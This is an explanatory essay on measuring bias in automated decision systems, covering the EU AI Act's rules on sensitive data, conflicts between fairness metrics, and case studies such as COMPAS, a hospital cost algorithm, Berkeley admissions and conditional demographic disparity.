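Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 allowed providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to use special-category data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, which include many hiring and credit-scoring tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a. It has been in force since 27 July 2026. The permission now also covers deployers, the organisations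 that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The recitals give the example of tools that assess applications for public permits, where bias could keep some groups from using public services.

The permission remains an exception. An organisation may process the data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose. It must limit re-use, control and document access, and record why it needed the data. It may not pass the data to other parties or give them access, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. For the newly added organisations and systems, the article states that it creates no obligation to look for bias. The National Law Review reported that in January 2026, before the final text,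 the EU's data protection bodies had asked for a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards.

These conditions protect the people in the dataset, but they could make the system harder to challenge. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would keep the sensitive records from an outside researcher or a claimant. By the time a dispute reaches court, the company may have had to delete them, leaving only its own summary of the test, with the populations and measures it chose. The Act does not prescribe those choices. Grazioso and colleagues observe that it requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible bias but does not specify how to measure it.

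### Could a legislature fix the numbers?

A legislature could make these choices instead of judges. It could require recruiters to compare all applicants, by sex and by ethnic group, over the past twelve months, and treat a ratio below 0.8 as prima facie discrimination. A program could check that every night. Wachter and colleagues argue that developers lack the democratic legitimacy to set such thresholds, but an elected parliament has it. They accept that their conclusion holds only under current law.

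A fixed rule would bring real gains. Zuiderveen Borgesius complains that the ban on indirect discrimination is an open-ended standard that is often hard to apply. With a fixed rule, a small firm would know what to test before buying a system, and a rejected applicant could find out fairly cheaply whether there was a case to bring. A company could no longer choose whichever measure made its system look best, and the same figures would lead to the same result in Lisbon and Helsinki.

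But companies would manipulate the ratio. If 100 men and 100 women apply to a firm and it hires 50 of the men and 39 of the women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.78. The firm could reach 0.8 by hiring one more woman. It could also reject two of the men it would have hired, which raises the ratio to 0.81 without helping anyone. Or it could advertise to attract 25 more male applicants who have no chance of being hired. The men's selection rate would then fall from 50 to 40 percent and the ratio would rise to 0.98, with no change in who gets hired. To prevent this, the statute would have to define a genuine applicant, which would reopen the dispute over qualifications.

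A single threshold would also ignore how serious the harm is. A ratio of 0.85 might be acceptable for shop discounts but not for kidney transplants. If only ten people from a small minority applied, the difference might never be statistically significant, however badly the system treated them. The legislature could set different thresholds for different sectors, and Zuiderveen Borgesius favours sector-specific rules over general ones. Each refinement would make the law fairer but harder to apply, because someone would have to decide which of its many categories a new system belonged to.

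The consequences of falling below the threshold also matter. If a company then only has to investigate and explain itself, a mistake in either direction does fairly little harm, provided that people can still bring claims when the ratio is above the threshold. New York City's audit law for hiring tools requires even less, since employers must publish their ratios but don't have to reach any particular value. A threshold that made every system above it lawful would be much more dangerous. For example, a beard ban might reduce a firm's overall hiring rate for Asian men only slightly, leaving the ratio at 0.95, while excluding every observant Sikh.

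## Why fairness measures conflict and depend on recorded outcomes

An analyst can compare selection rates without knowing whether the decisions were correct. A lender that approves equal shares of men and women may still be turning away women who would have repaid and approving men who will not. Computer scientists have therefore proposed fairness measures that also use the recorded outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid the loan. But these measures often conflict, and they are reliable only if the recorded outcomes are accurate.

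### The main measures

Let G be a person's group, Y the recorded outcome and Ŷ the system's prediction of Y. Y is 1 for people who have the outcome and 0 for everyone else. A prediction of 1 counts as "positive" even when it is bad news, such as a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

Demographic parity means that the same share of each group receives a positive prediction:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

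P is a proportion, calculated only among the people described after the vertical bar, here the members of group a or group b.

Equalised odds compares people whose recorded outcomes are the same. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the system wrongly predicted to have it. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the system missed. Equalised odds requires both rates to match across groups:

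P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

Predictive parity starts from the prediction instead. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with a positive prediction who do have the outcome, and it should be the same in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b)

Many systems produce a score S rather than a yes or no. As Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines it, a score is calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whichever group they belong to:

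P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b), for every score s

A calibrated score can still violate predictive parity once someone sets a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5, and the people above it mostly score 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other. A score of 0.6 corresponds to the same probability in both groups, but positive predictions are right about 90 percent of the time in the first group and about 60 percent in the second.

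Dozens of fairness measures exist. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) sorts them into families that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan named independence (which includes demographic parity), separation (equalised odds) and sufficiency (calibration and predictive parity).

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova found an equation that links the error rates to the base rate. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people have the outcome.

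1. The system correctly identifies (1 − FNR) × pN of them. These are the true positives.
2. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives.
3. The false positive rate is that number divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome.

N cancels out, which leaves

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

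The term p/(1 − p) is the odds of the outcome in the group, (1 − PPV)/PPV is the number of false alarms per correct alarm, and 1 − FNR is the share of real cases that the system catches. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

For example, take two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50 and 20 percent, and a system with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both.

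| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The system catches the same share of real cases in each group, and its positive predictions are equally reliable. Yet it wrongly flags people in group A four times as often as people in group B. The equation doesn't depend on how the predictions are made, so a human judge with the same PPV and FNR would have the same false positive rates.

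A developer can equalise any two of the three quantities at the expense of the third. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 5 percent at the same PPV, the system would have to miss 400 of the 500 real cases instead of 100. Alternatively, the developer could equalise both error rates by letting the false positive rate in group B rise to 20 percent. There would then be 160 false positives alongside the 160 true ones, and a positive prediction in group B would be right only half the time. (There is one escape. If the PPV is 1, there are no false positives in either group, and the base rates no longer matter.)

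Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups, in a stricter sense than Chouldechova's. Of the people in each group who score 0.7, 70 percent must have the outcome.
- Balance for the positive class. People who have the outcome must get the same average score in both groups.
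- Balance for the negative class. People who do not have the outcome must also get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate, so

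p = py + (1 − p)x

If x and y are the same in both groups, only one value of p solves this equation, so both groups must have the same p. The exception is when x = 0 and y = 1, meaning that everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. The equation then holds for every p.

Groups rarely have exactly equal base rates, and no system predicts people perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that relaxing the conditions slightly does not help much, because a score can come close to meeting all three only if base rates are nearly equal or predictions are nearly perfect.

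Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds too. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show that a system can satisfy both only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are random. If the error rates are the same in both groups, the difference between the shares that receive a positive prediction is

(pₐ − p_b) × (1 − FNR − FPR)

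The second factor is zero only when the system gives positive predictions equally often to people with and without the outcome. Bargh and colleagues imagine a bank where 10 percent of younger and 33 percent of older applicants would repay a mortgage on time. If the bank picks 30 percent of each group regardless of who will repay, it satisfies both measures perfectly, but its selection does not help it identify who will repay.

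### The COMPAS dispute

These theorems grew out of an argument about COMPAS, the reoffending score. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method behind ProPublica's 2016 investigation by Angwin and colleagues. ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested again within two years. The scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted those above 4 as higher risk.

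| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk but not rearrested (FPR) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk but rearrested (FNR) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Rearrested, among those rated higher risk (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, pointed to the last row, which shows that the score came close to predictive parity, meaning that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended the score as calibrated. Some critics also said that ProPublica's cut-off was too low and should have been 7, but Chouldechova found large gaps in the error rates at that cut-off too.

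Both sides' calculations were correct. Putting ProPublica's counts into Chouldechova's equation reproduces the false positive rates of 44.9 percent for Black defendants and 23.5 percent for white defendants. The odds of rearrest were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. Among defendants whom the police rearrested, COMPAS flagged 1.38 times as large a share of Black defendants as of white defendants. The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants partly offset these differences, by a factor of 0.85. Multiplying the three factors gives a false positive rate 1.9 times as high for Black defendants. Northpointe could have removed the gap while holding the PPV for Black defendants at the level for white defendants, but Chouldechova calculates that COMPAS would then have missed about 70 percent of the Black defendants whom the police later rearrested.

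The gap in false positive rates can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which a high-risk rating brings a longer sentence. Among people who will not be rearrested, the average difference in sentence between two groups is the extra time multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. If a high rating added 12 months, Black defendants who will not be rearrested would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who will not be. The direction of the harm reverses if a high score brings help rather than punishment. For example, a federal tool meant to decide who gets support after release disadvantages people it wrongly rates as low risk.

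### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that unequal error rates need not be unfair. In his thought experiment, each person has a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. Before the coins are flipped, a program reads each label and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. The program uses the best possible information and doesn't use room assignments, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to the people in either room.

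Yet the rooms may contain different mixes of coins. Suppose room A has 60 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 40 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 50 with coins labelled 0.6 and 50 with coins labelled 0.4. About 50 people in each room will flip heads, so even the base rates are equal. The program predicts heads for 60 people in room A and 50 in room B. Its expected false positive rate is 30 percent in A and 40 percent in B, its false negative rate is 10 percent in A and 40 percent in B, and its PPV is 75 percent in A and 60 percent in B. Only calibration within groups is still satisfied, since a coin labelled 0.6 lands heads 60 percent of the time in any room. Hedden concludes that, of the statistical criteria he considers, only calibration might be necessary for fairness.

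Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues replied in *People Are Not Coins* (2022) that a coin's label states a fact about that coin, whereas a defendant's risk score comes from the records of other people who resembled the defendant in certain ways. They see a moral difference between judging people on information about themselves and judging them on how others behaved, so group measures may matter for risk scores even if they do not matter for coins.

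The reply limits what Hedden's coin example shows, but it does not establish that equal error rates are necessary for fairness. The example still refutes the idea that a gap in error rates alone proves unfairness. It gives no reason to look for a cause of the gap, because anyone who distrusted the coin program could check the labels and find them correct, whereas nobody can look up a defendant's true chance of reoffending. The example also assumes that everyone can see how the coins landed.

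### Rearrest and reoffending

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute relied on ProPublica's rearrest records, which contained a fairly basic mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) shows that ProPublica collected arrests only up to 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped the people scored after that date who had no new arrest but kept the 998 who did. This raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent.

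The mistake distorted PPV, the figure ProPublica's opponents relied on, more than the error rates ProPublica relied on. The false positive rate did not change, because it is calculated only from people without a new arrest, and the false negative rate barely moved. But PPV depends on the base rate. Chouldechova's equation implies that correcting the data lowers the overall PPV from 61 to about 52 percent, if the false negative rate stays at 37 percent.

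Even with corrected records, rearrest is not the same as reoffending. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, every error rate in the table above may be misleading.

In their 2026 reassessment of COMPAS, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai compared a standard model with one they had adjusted to classify Black and other defendants as high risk at nearly the same rate. They used Barenstein's correction and checked both models against later arrests. With the adjusted model, the number of Black defendants wrongly rated high risk fell from 63 to 2, while the number rated low risk but later rearrested rose from 107 to 250. For all other defendants, wrong high-risk ratings fell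 from 27 to 1 and missed rearrests rose from 124 to 171.

The adjusted model looks clearly less accurate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai answer that it is less accurate only at predicting arrests, which nobody should want to predict for their own sake. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, some of the 143 additional misses among Black defendants are people whom fair policing would have left alone. That is a good reason to distrust the usual claim that fairness reduces accuracy, but it does not show that no accuracy was lost. We cannot tell from the figures how many of the 143 committed serious crimes. The adjusted model also seems to have reached parity mostly by rating hardly anyone high risk, which a court could do without the software.

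### Two histories behind the same records

An invented example makes the difficulty exact. A company has rated the performance of 100 workers in group A and 100 in group B, and its records show 60 good performers in A and 40 in B. At least two different histories could lie behind these records:

- The ratings are accurate. There really are 60 good performers in group A and 40 in group B.
- The ratings are biased. There are 60 good performers in each group, but supervisors marked down 20 of those in group B, or a third of them.

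Suppose a program learns to predict the ratings perfectly, and the company uses it to decide whom to promote. The program picks 60 people from group A and 40 from group B. Measured against the records, both error rates are zero and the PPV is 1 in each group, so the program satisfies equalised odds and predictive parity.

If the ratings are accurate, the program has found every good performer. If supervisors marked people down, it has rejected 20 of the 60 good performers in group B and none in group A. Its actual false negative rate is then 33 percent for B and zero for A, although the rate calculated from the ratings is zero for both.

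A different formula can't fix this. Any measure that uses only predictions, recorded outcomes and group membership gives the same result under both histories, because the 200-row table it is calculated from is the same. Adding a column for age or education would help only if its contents differed between the two histories. A table with 200 million rows would have the same problem.

Demographic parity is a partial exception because it does not use the recorded outcome. Bargh and colleagues point out that this makes it practical where trustworthy outcomes do not exist. But it cannot distinguish the two histories either, because it shows a gap of 20 percentage points in both. That gap reflects real differences in performance in one history and the supervisors' mistakes in the other.

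### Health costs and medical need

Sometimes an organisation does hold a second record that can expose the fault. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found one when they studied a commercial program that American hospitals use to decide which patients should get extra help with complex health problems (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019). According to Carey and Wu, the program is applied to roughly 200 million people a year.

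The program predicted what each patient would cost rather than how ill they would be, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, bills, diagnoses and test results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the score would have passed a calibration test against cost, the recorded outcome.

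Diagnoses and test results showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically enrolled patients in the extra-care programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than equally ill white patients. They had more trouble getting care, and some had reason to distrust the people offering it. The scoring program treated their lower use of care as a sign of better health.

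Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those whom the score selected automatically. In a simulation, they replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, and the Black share rose to 46.5 percent. They also trained new models on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer later worked with them on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84 percent.

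The 46.5 percent figure is higher than the 26.7 percent one because the simulation used knowledge of how ill the patients turned out to be, which a real model has to predict. People often quote the larger number as if a better target would achieve it. Changing the target greatly reduced the problem, but that doesn't mean the new target was right. Chronic conditions are an imperfect record of need, since a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the file, and people who rarely see a doctor will have fewer diagnoses.

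### Two readings of Amazon's tool

No comparable second record is public for a recruitment tool that Amazon developed and then abandoned. The program marked down résumés with signs that the applicant was a woman, such as membership of a women's chess team or a degree from a women's college. Amazon says it never used the tool. Weerts and colleagues trace the problem to the program's training records, in which Amazon had mostly hired men for technical jobs, and offer two explanations for those records.

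One possibility is that Amazon's past decisions were a poor measure of how good the applicants were, because recruiters had underrated women. The program would then have copied their mistake. This matches the history in which supervisors marked down good performers. The other possibility is that the decisions measured suitability reasonably well, and the unfairness came earlier, when schools, universities and previous employers steered women away from technical work and left them with less of the experience that Amazon wanted.

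The two explanations have different remedies. If recruiters underrated women, Amazon should stop treating their decisions as correct and find a better measure of ability. If women had fewer opportunities earlier on, better measurement would confirm the gap, and someone would have to decide whether an employer should help close it. Both explanations could be partly right. Either way, developers usually test a program on records from the same source as those it learned from, so a high accuracy score would mean little until somebody had settled what the records measured.

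If the program learned by comparing successful with unsuccessful résumés, a shortage of female applicants alone would not explain why it penalized women. Suppose 1,000 men and 50 women apply, and the company hires 10 percent of each group. It hires 100 men and only five women, but being a woman does not predict rejection. For the program to learn a penalty, the company must have hired women at a lower rate than men with similar résumés, or the women's résumés must have differed in ways that the program could not otherwise capture.

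### Stating the assumptions

One response to this problem is measurement modelling, an approach that Jacobs and Wallach (2021) borrow from the social sciences in *Measurement and Fairness*. Developers cannot directly observe qualities such as creditworthiness, health need and risk to society, so they infer them from things they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach want developers to write down the assumptions that connect the two. In a passage quoted in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, they criticise one such assumption in COMPAS, that arrests can stand in for crimes.

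Once an assumption is written down, people can test it. An auditor could check whether two supervisors give the same worker the same performance rating, whether ratings agree with sales figures or customer reviews, and whether they predict how well people do after a promotion. Jacobs and Wallach also apply this approach to fairness, which people understand in conflicting ways and which no single formula captures. Developers must still decide what to do when the tests disagree, but they can investigate specific problems with the data instead of being suspicious of it in general.

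In *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish between what a decision-maker would like to know about people and what the data contain. They describe two opposing worldviews about the gap between them: "what you see is what you get", in which the data describe people accurately, and "we're all equal", in which the groups do not really differ and any difference in the data comes from a distortion. They argue that a method that is fair under one worldview can be unfair under the other, so a developer has to choose between them.

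This is useful mainly because it forces people to say what they believe. Weerts and colleagues identify similar assumptions behind individual fairness measures. Someone who demands demographic parity assumes that a person's claim to a benefit does not depend on the recorded outcome, either because the record is wrong or because it reflects an injustice that should not be repeated. Someone who demands equalised odds accepts the recorded outcome as a good reason for treating people differently. But holding a worldview is not evidence that it is correct, and many positions between the two worldviews are possible. For example, if group B in the company really had 50 good performers, the data would be distorted and the groups would still differ.

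Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, go further and recommend one type of fairness measure over another. They divide the measures into "bias preserving" and "bias transforming" ones. Equalised odds is bias preserving, because a program that reproduced every recorded outcome would satisfy it perfectly, even if injustice had shaped those outcomes. Demographic parity is bias transforming, because a program that reproduced unequal outcomes would violate it. They argue that EU non-discrimination law aims to change society so that opportunities are more equal, as well as to prevent new discrimination. On this view, bias-transforming measures are the better default, and a company that relies on a bias-preserving measure may create prima facie discrimination and should have to justify its choice.

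This reading of what the law is for has a lot in its favour. It also puts the burden on the company, which knows more about its records than a claimant does. But it faces several objections as a guide to choosing a formula.

Wachter and colleagues call equalised odds "bias preserving", which can mislead. The measure preserves whatever is in the records, and accurate records may contain no statistical bias, as with an illness that really is more common in one sex. Accurate records may still reflect past injustice, as those of Amazon's applicants do on one reading, but that has to be shown for each case and does not follow from the type of measure.

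Equal numbers also do not remedy the wrongs done to individuals. Suppose the company with the biased ratings promotes 50 people from each group. In group B, it promotes the 40 with good ratings and picks ten more at random from the 60 with poor ones. Only 20 of those 60 are good performers whom supervisors marked down, so the ten would include three or four of them. The other six or seven would be weak performers, and most of the people the company had wronged would still not be promoted. Carey and Wu describe a worse case, in which an organisation selects carefully from one group and at random from the other and still achieves parity.

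In the health-care case, demographic parity would have done harm. Black patients were about 12 percent of the patients studied and 17.7 percent of those selected for extra care. Equal selection rates would have required the hospital to enrol fewer of them, although they were already getting less help than their illnesses required. A measure that ignores the recorded outcome is unaffected by that outcome's faults, but it also does not account for real differences in need.

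EU law also limits how disparities can be corrected. Weerts and colleagues point out that reaching parity by taking benefits away from the better-off group is contrary to the EU Court of Justice's decision in *Milkova*. Until an employer or legislature has put equal treatment in place, the disadvantaged group must get what the favoured group already has. If a developer instead sets a lower cut-off for one group, the closest precedents are the quota cases *Kalanke* and *Marschall*, in which the Court accepted flexible preferences but not automatic ones. A program that applies a fixed adjustment to every member of a group looks much like an automatic preference.

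### Evidence from outside the records

A second measurement can distinguish accurate records from biased ones if it does not share the faults of the first. In the company with the performance ratings, an auditor could choose 20 of the 60 poorly rated workers in group B at random and have outsiders assess their work without knowing their group or their rating. If the ratings are accurate, none of the 20 should be good performers. If supervisors marked people down, a third of the 60 are good performers, and the chance of finding none in a sample of 20 is less than one in a thousand. Finding assessors whose judgement everyone accepts is harder than the statistics, since an outsider may have the same prejudices as the supervisors.

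Another obstacle is that lenders and employers learn outcomes only for the people they accept. A bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. It could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and see whether they repay, which costs money but produces evidence that reanalyzing old loans cannot. An employer could give every applicant the same practical task.

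Researchers can check arrest records in the United States against several outside sources, which do not all lead to the same conclusion. Drug offences provide the clearest evidence of biased records. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite survey data in which Black people are an estimated 12.5 percent of illegal drug users but 29 percent of those arrested for drug offences. By those figures, the number of arrests per user is almost three times as high for Black people as for everyone else. Drug users may underreport their use, and people who sell drugs attract more police attention than people who only use them, but only a large error could explain a gap that large.

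They also cite hit rates, the share of police stops that turn something up. In one study of stop and frisk in New York, the rate was 2.5 percent for Black people and 11 percent for white people, which suggests that officers stopped Black people on weaker evidence. Convictions are a less helpful check because courts convict only people the police have arrested. Conviction records can reveal arrests that should not have happened, but not crimes that led to no arrest.

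For serious violent crimes short of murder, by contrast, police arrested Black and white people roughly in proportion to their involvement, according to *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (2021). In that report, Allen Beck of the US Bureau of Justice Statistics compared arrests with what victims told a national survey about their attackers. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research that finds no higher rate of violent crime among Black people after adjusting for poverty and neighbourhood conditions. That research helps explain why offending rates differ, but it cannot show whether arrests track offending, because the adjustment removes part of the difference that arrests are supposed to reflect.

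ProPublica tested COMPAS against an outcome that counted any new offence except traffic tickets and some minor violations, so it combined arrests for drug possession with arrests for robbery. A correction large enough for drug possession would be too large for robbery. A developer would need to separate the offences and find outside evidence for each before making a correction.

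## Which differences between groups may be held constant

An organisation asked to explain a disparity usually answers that the groups differ in a way that matters to the decision. Applicants from the group rejected more often may have had less experience, for instance, or applied for more competitive jobs. An analyst can test this by comparing only people who are alike in that respect, which statisticians call holding it constant, controlling for it or conditioning on it. If the gap disappears, the difference accounts for it arithmetically, but someone must still judge whether the difference ought to count.

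### Admissions at Berkeley

The best-known example comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university had 8,442 male and 4,321 female applicants, and it admitted about 44 percent of the men and 35 percent of the women. According to Wachter and colleagues, an associate dean feared a lawsuit. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined the figures and published their findings in *Science* in 1975. (Many accounts say that somebody did sue, but as *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) explains, no such court case exists.)

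Each department chose its own students, so the next step was to look for the departments that favoured men. The table below covers the six largest departments. The applicant numbers and admission rates come from the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, which reproduces them from a textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves.

| Department | Men applying | Men's admission rate | Women applying | Women's admission rate | Women's share of the admitted | Women's share of the rejected |
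|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | 15% | 6% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | 5% | 4% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | 63% | 66% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | 49% | 47% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | 64% | 68% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | 52% | 47% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% | 32% | 46% |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments but a much lower rate than men overall, because most of them applied to departments that admitted a smaller share of applicants. Departments A and B admitted 64 percent of their applicants, and the other four admitted 26 percent. Just over half of the men applied to A or B, but only 7 percent of the women did. If every department had admitted men and women at the same rate, the six together would still have admitted 45 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox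 when splitting data into parts shrinks, removes or reverses a difference between two groups.

### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues want courts to have figures of this kind whenever a claimant challenges an automated system. They credit the idea to Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders, who in 2013 divided a disparity into a part explained by an acceptable factor and a remainder they regarded as illegal. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, add that legal or subject experts must choose the explanatory factor in this approach.

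Conditional demographic disparity, or CDD, compares the protected group's shares of the rejected (D) and the accepted (A) among people who share some set of attributes R, such as having applied to the same department. It is present if

D_R > A_R

for any choice of R. The opposite, conditional demographic parity, means that the two shares are equal for every R. It amounts to equal selection rates among similar people. If a graduate school admits 70 percent of white applicants with a perfect grade average, it must admit 70 percent of Black applicants with a perfect grade average.

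Wachter and colleagues average the pairs of numbers from the six departments, weighting each department by its number of applicants. Before conditioning, women are 46 percent of the rejected and 32 percent of the admitted. After conditioning, the paper gives these shares as 40 and 42 percent. Both are slightly off because the paper's table has 313 admitted men in department B. The correct number, printed in the University of Toronto's *Handout 2*, is 353, or 63 percent of the 560 men who applied. Random Services' *Berkeley Admissions Data* has the same error. With 353, the shares after conditioning are 39 and 41 percent. Either way, conditioning turns a disparity of 14 percentage points against women into one of about two points in their favour.

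That small advantage comes almost entirely from department A. In the other five departments, women make up on average 48 percent of the admitted and 48 percent of the rejected. The gap in department A has a z of about 4.2, and chance would produce so large a gap less than once in 10,000 tries. Wachter and colleagues are therefore wrong to attribute it to chance on the grounds that few women applied there. Either the department favoured women or the women who applied to it were unusually strong, and we cannot tell which from the table.

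An average can also hide disparities that point in opposite directions. In the earlier example of the firm, one department head rejects every woman and the other rejects every man. Holding the department constant shows a disparity of 62.5 points against women in one department and 62.5 points against men in the other, but the weighted average of the two is zero.

CDD measures the size of a disparity among people who share the chosen attributes. Wachter and colleagues warn that it cannot establish that the disparity is illegal or unjustified, so they designed it to report the size without giving a pass or fail result.

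They do argue that conditional parity fits EU law. Any set of decisions that satisfies it selects as many people from each group as a procedure that sorts people by R, ranks each protected group separately within each value, and takes the same top fraction of each. But this procedure is only as fair as the choice of R. With height as R, the Greek police school would have satisfied conditional parity, because it took the same fraction of men and women at every height, including none of those under 1.70 m.

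### CDD in software

Amazon built CDD into SageMaker Clarify, a tool that checks machine-learning models for disparities. In AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, the formula is

CDD = (1/n) × Σ nᵢ(Dᵢ − Aᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of people in subgroup i and n is the total. The page uses the Berkeley figures as its example and refers readers to Wachter and colleagues. For the six departments, the result is +0.14 with nothing held constant and −0.02 by department.

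Amazon's Clarify software lets users choose what to hold constant by naming a column of the data, as AWS's *Parameters to Monitor Bias Drift* explains, but the setting is optional. Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, and AWS's *Clarify availability change* advises users to calculate bias measures in their own code.

The condition is easy to get wrong. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, has a function called "conditional demographic disparity" that takes a protected characteristic but no separate condition. It averages the disparities of the protected groups themselves. Given only the sex of Berkeley's applicants and whether they got in, the function would return about −0.03, which is very close to the correct answer, but it would do so without any data on departments.

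### Included and omitted variables

Whether to hold the department constant at Berkeley depends on the complaint. If a claimant accuses the admissions committees of marking women down, it should probably be held constant, since each committee could choose only among its own applicants. Another claimant might object to how the university distributed its places. Department A had room for almost two-thirds of its applicants and department F for about one in sixteen. The university could have narrowed the overall gap between men's and women's admission rates by paying for more places in departments popular with women, even if no committee had changed how it judged applicants. Holding the department constant would hide the difference this claimant objects to.

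Earlier influences may also have shaped the women's choice of department. The University of Hong Kong's *Basic statistics*, a teaching page, suggests that any fault lay earlier in education, because the departments that were easier to enter tended to be more mathematical and schools prepared girls less well in mathematics. In that case, the admissions committees would not be at fault. If university staff had steered women away from departments A and B, however, the admissions figures would look the same, but the university would be responsible for the difference in choices that it was offering as an explanation.

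The legal scholar Ian Ayres made a similar argument about *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 United States Supreme Court case. The company considered employees for promotion only if they had a high-school diploma, which excluded most of its Black workers (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018, *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*). The Court found that the diploma had little to do with how well people did the job. Ayres pointed out that an analyst who controlled for diplomas would have found a smaller racial gap, but that this would have been no defence, because the workers were challenging the diploma requirement itself. He calls this error included-variable bias.

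The opposite error, omitted-variable bias, arises when an analyst leaves out something relevant. Jung and colleagues give the example of lending officers who look at each applicant's payment history. If payment history differs by race and is missing from the analyst's data, the officers may appear to discriminate when they are treating equally reliable applicants alike.

These errors are opposites, and the same data can support either diagnosis. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for a job, and 60 of the white applicants and 20 of the Black applicants hold a certificate. The employer hires half of the certificate holders and nobody else. Overall, 30 percent of white applicants and 10 percent of Black applicants are hired, but among certificate holders the rate is 50 percent for both groups. If the job is driving a lorry and the certificate is a lorry licence, ignoring it creates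 a false alarm. If the certificate is a diploma that the work does not require, controlling for it conceals the problem in *Griggs*. An analyst who had only these figures, and did not know what the certificate was, could not tell which error to avoid.

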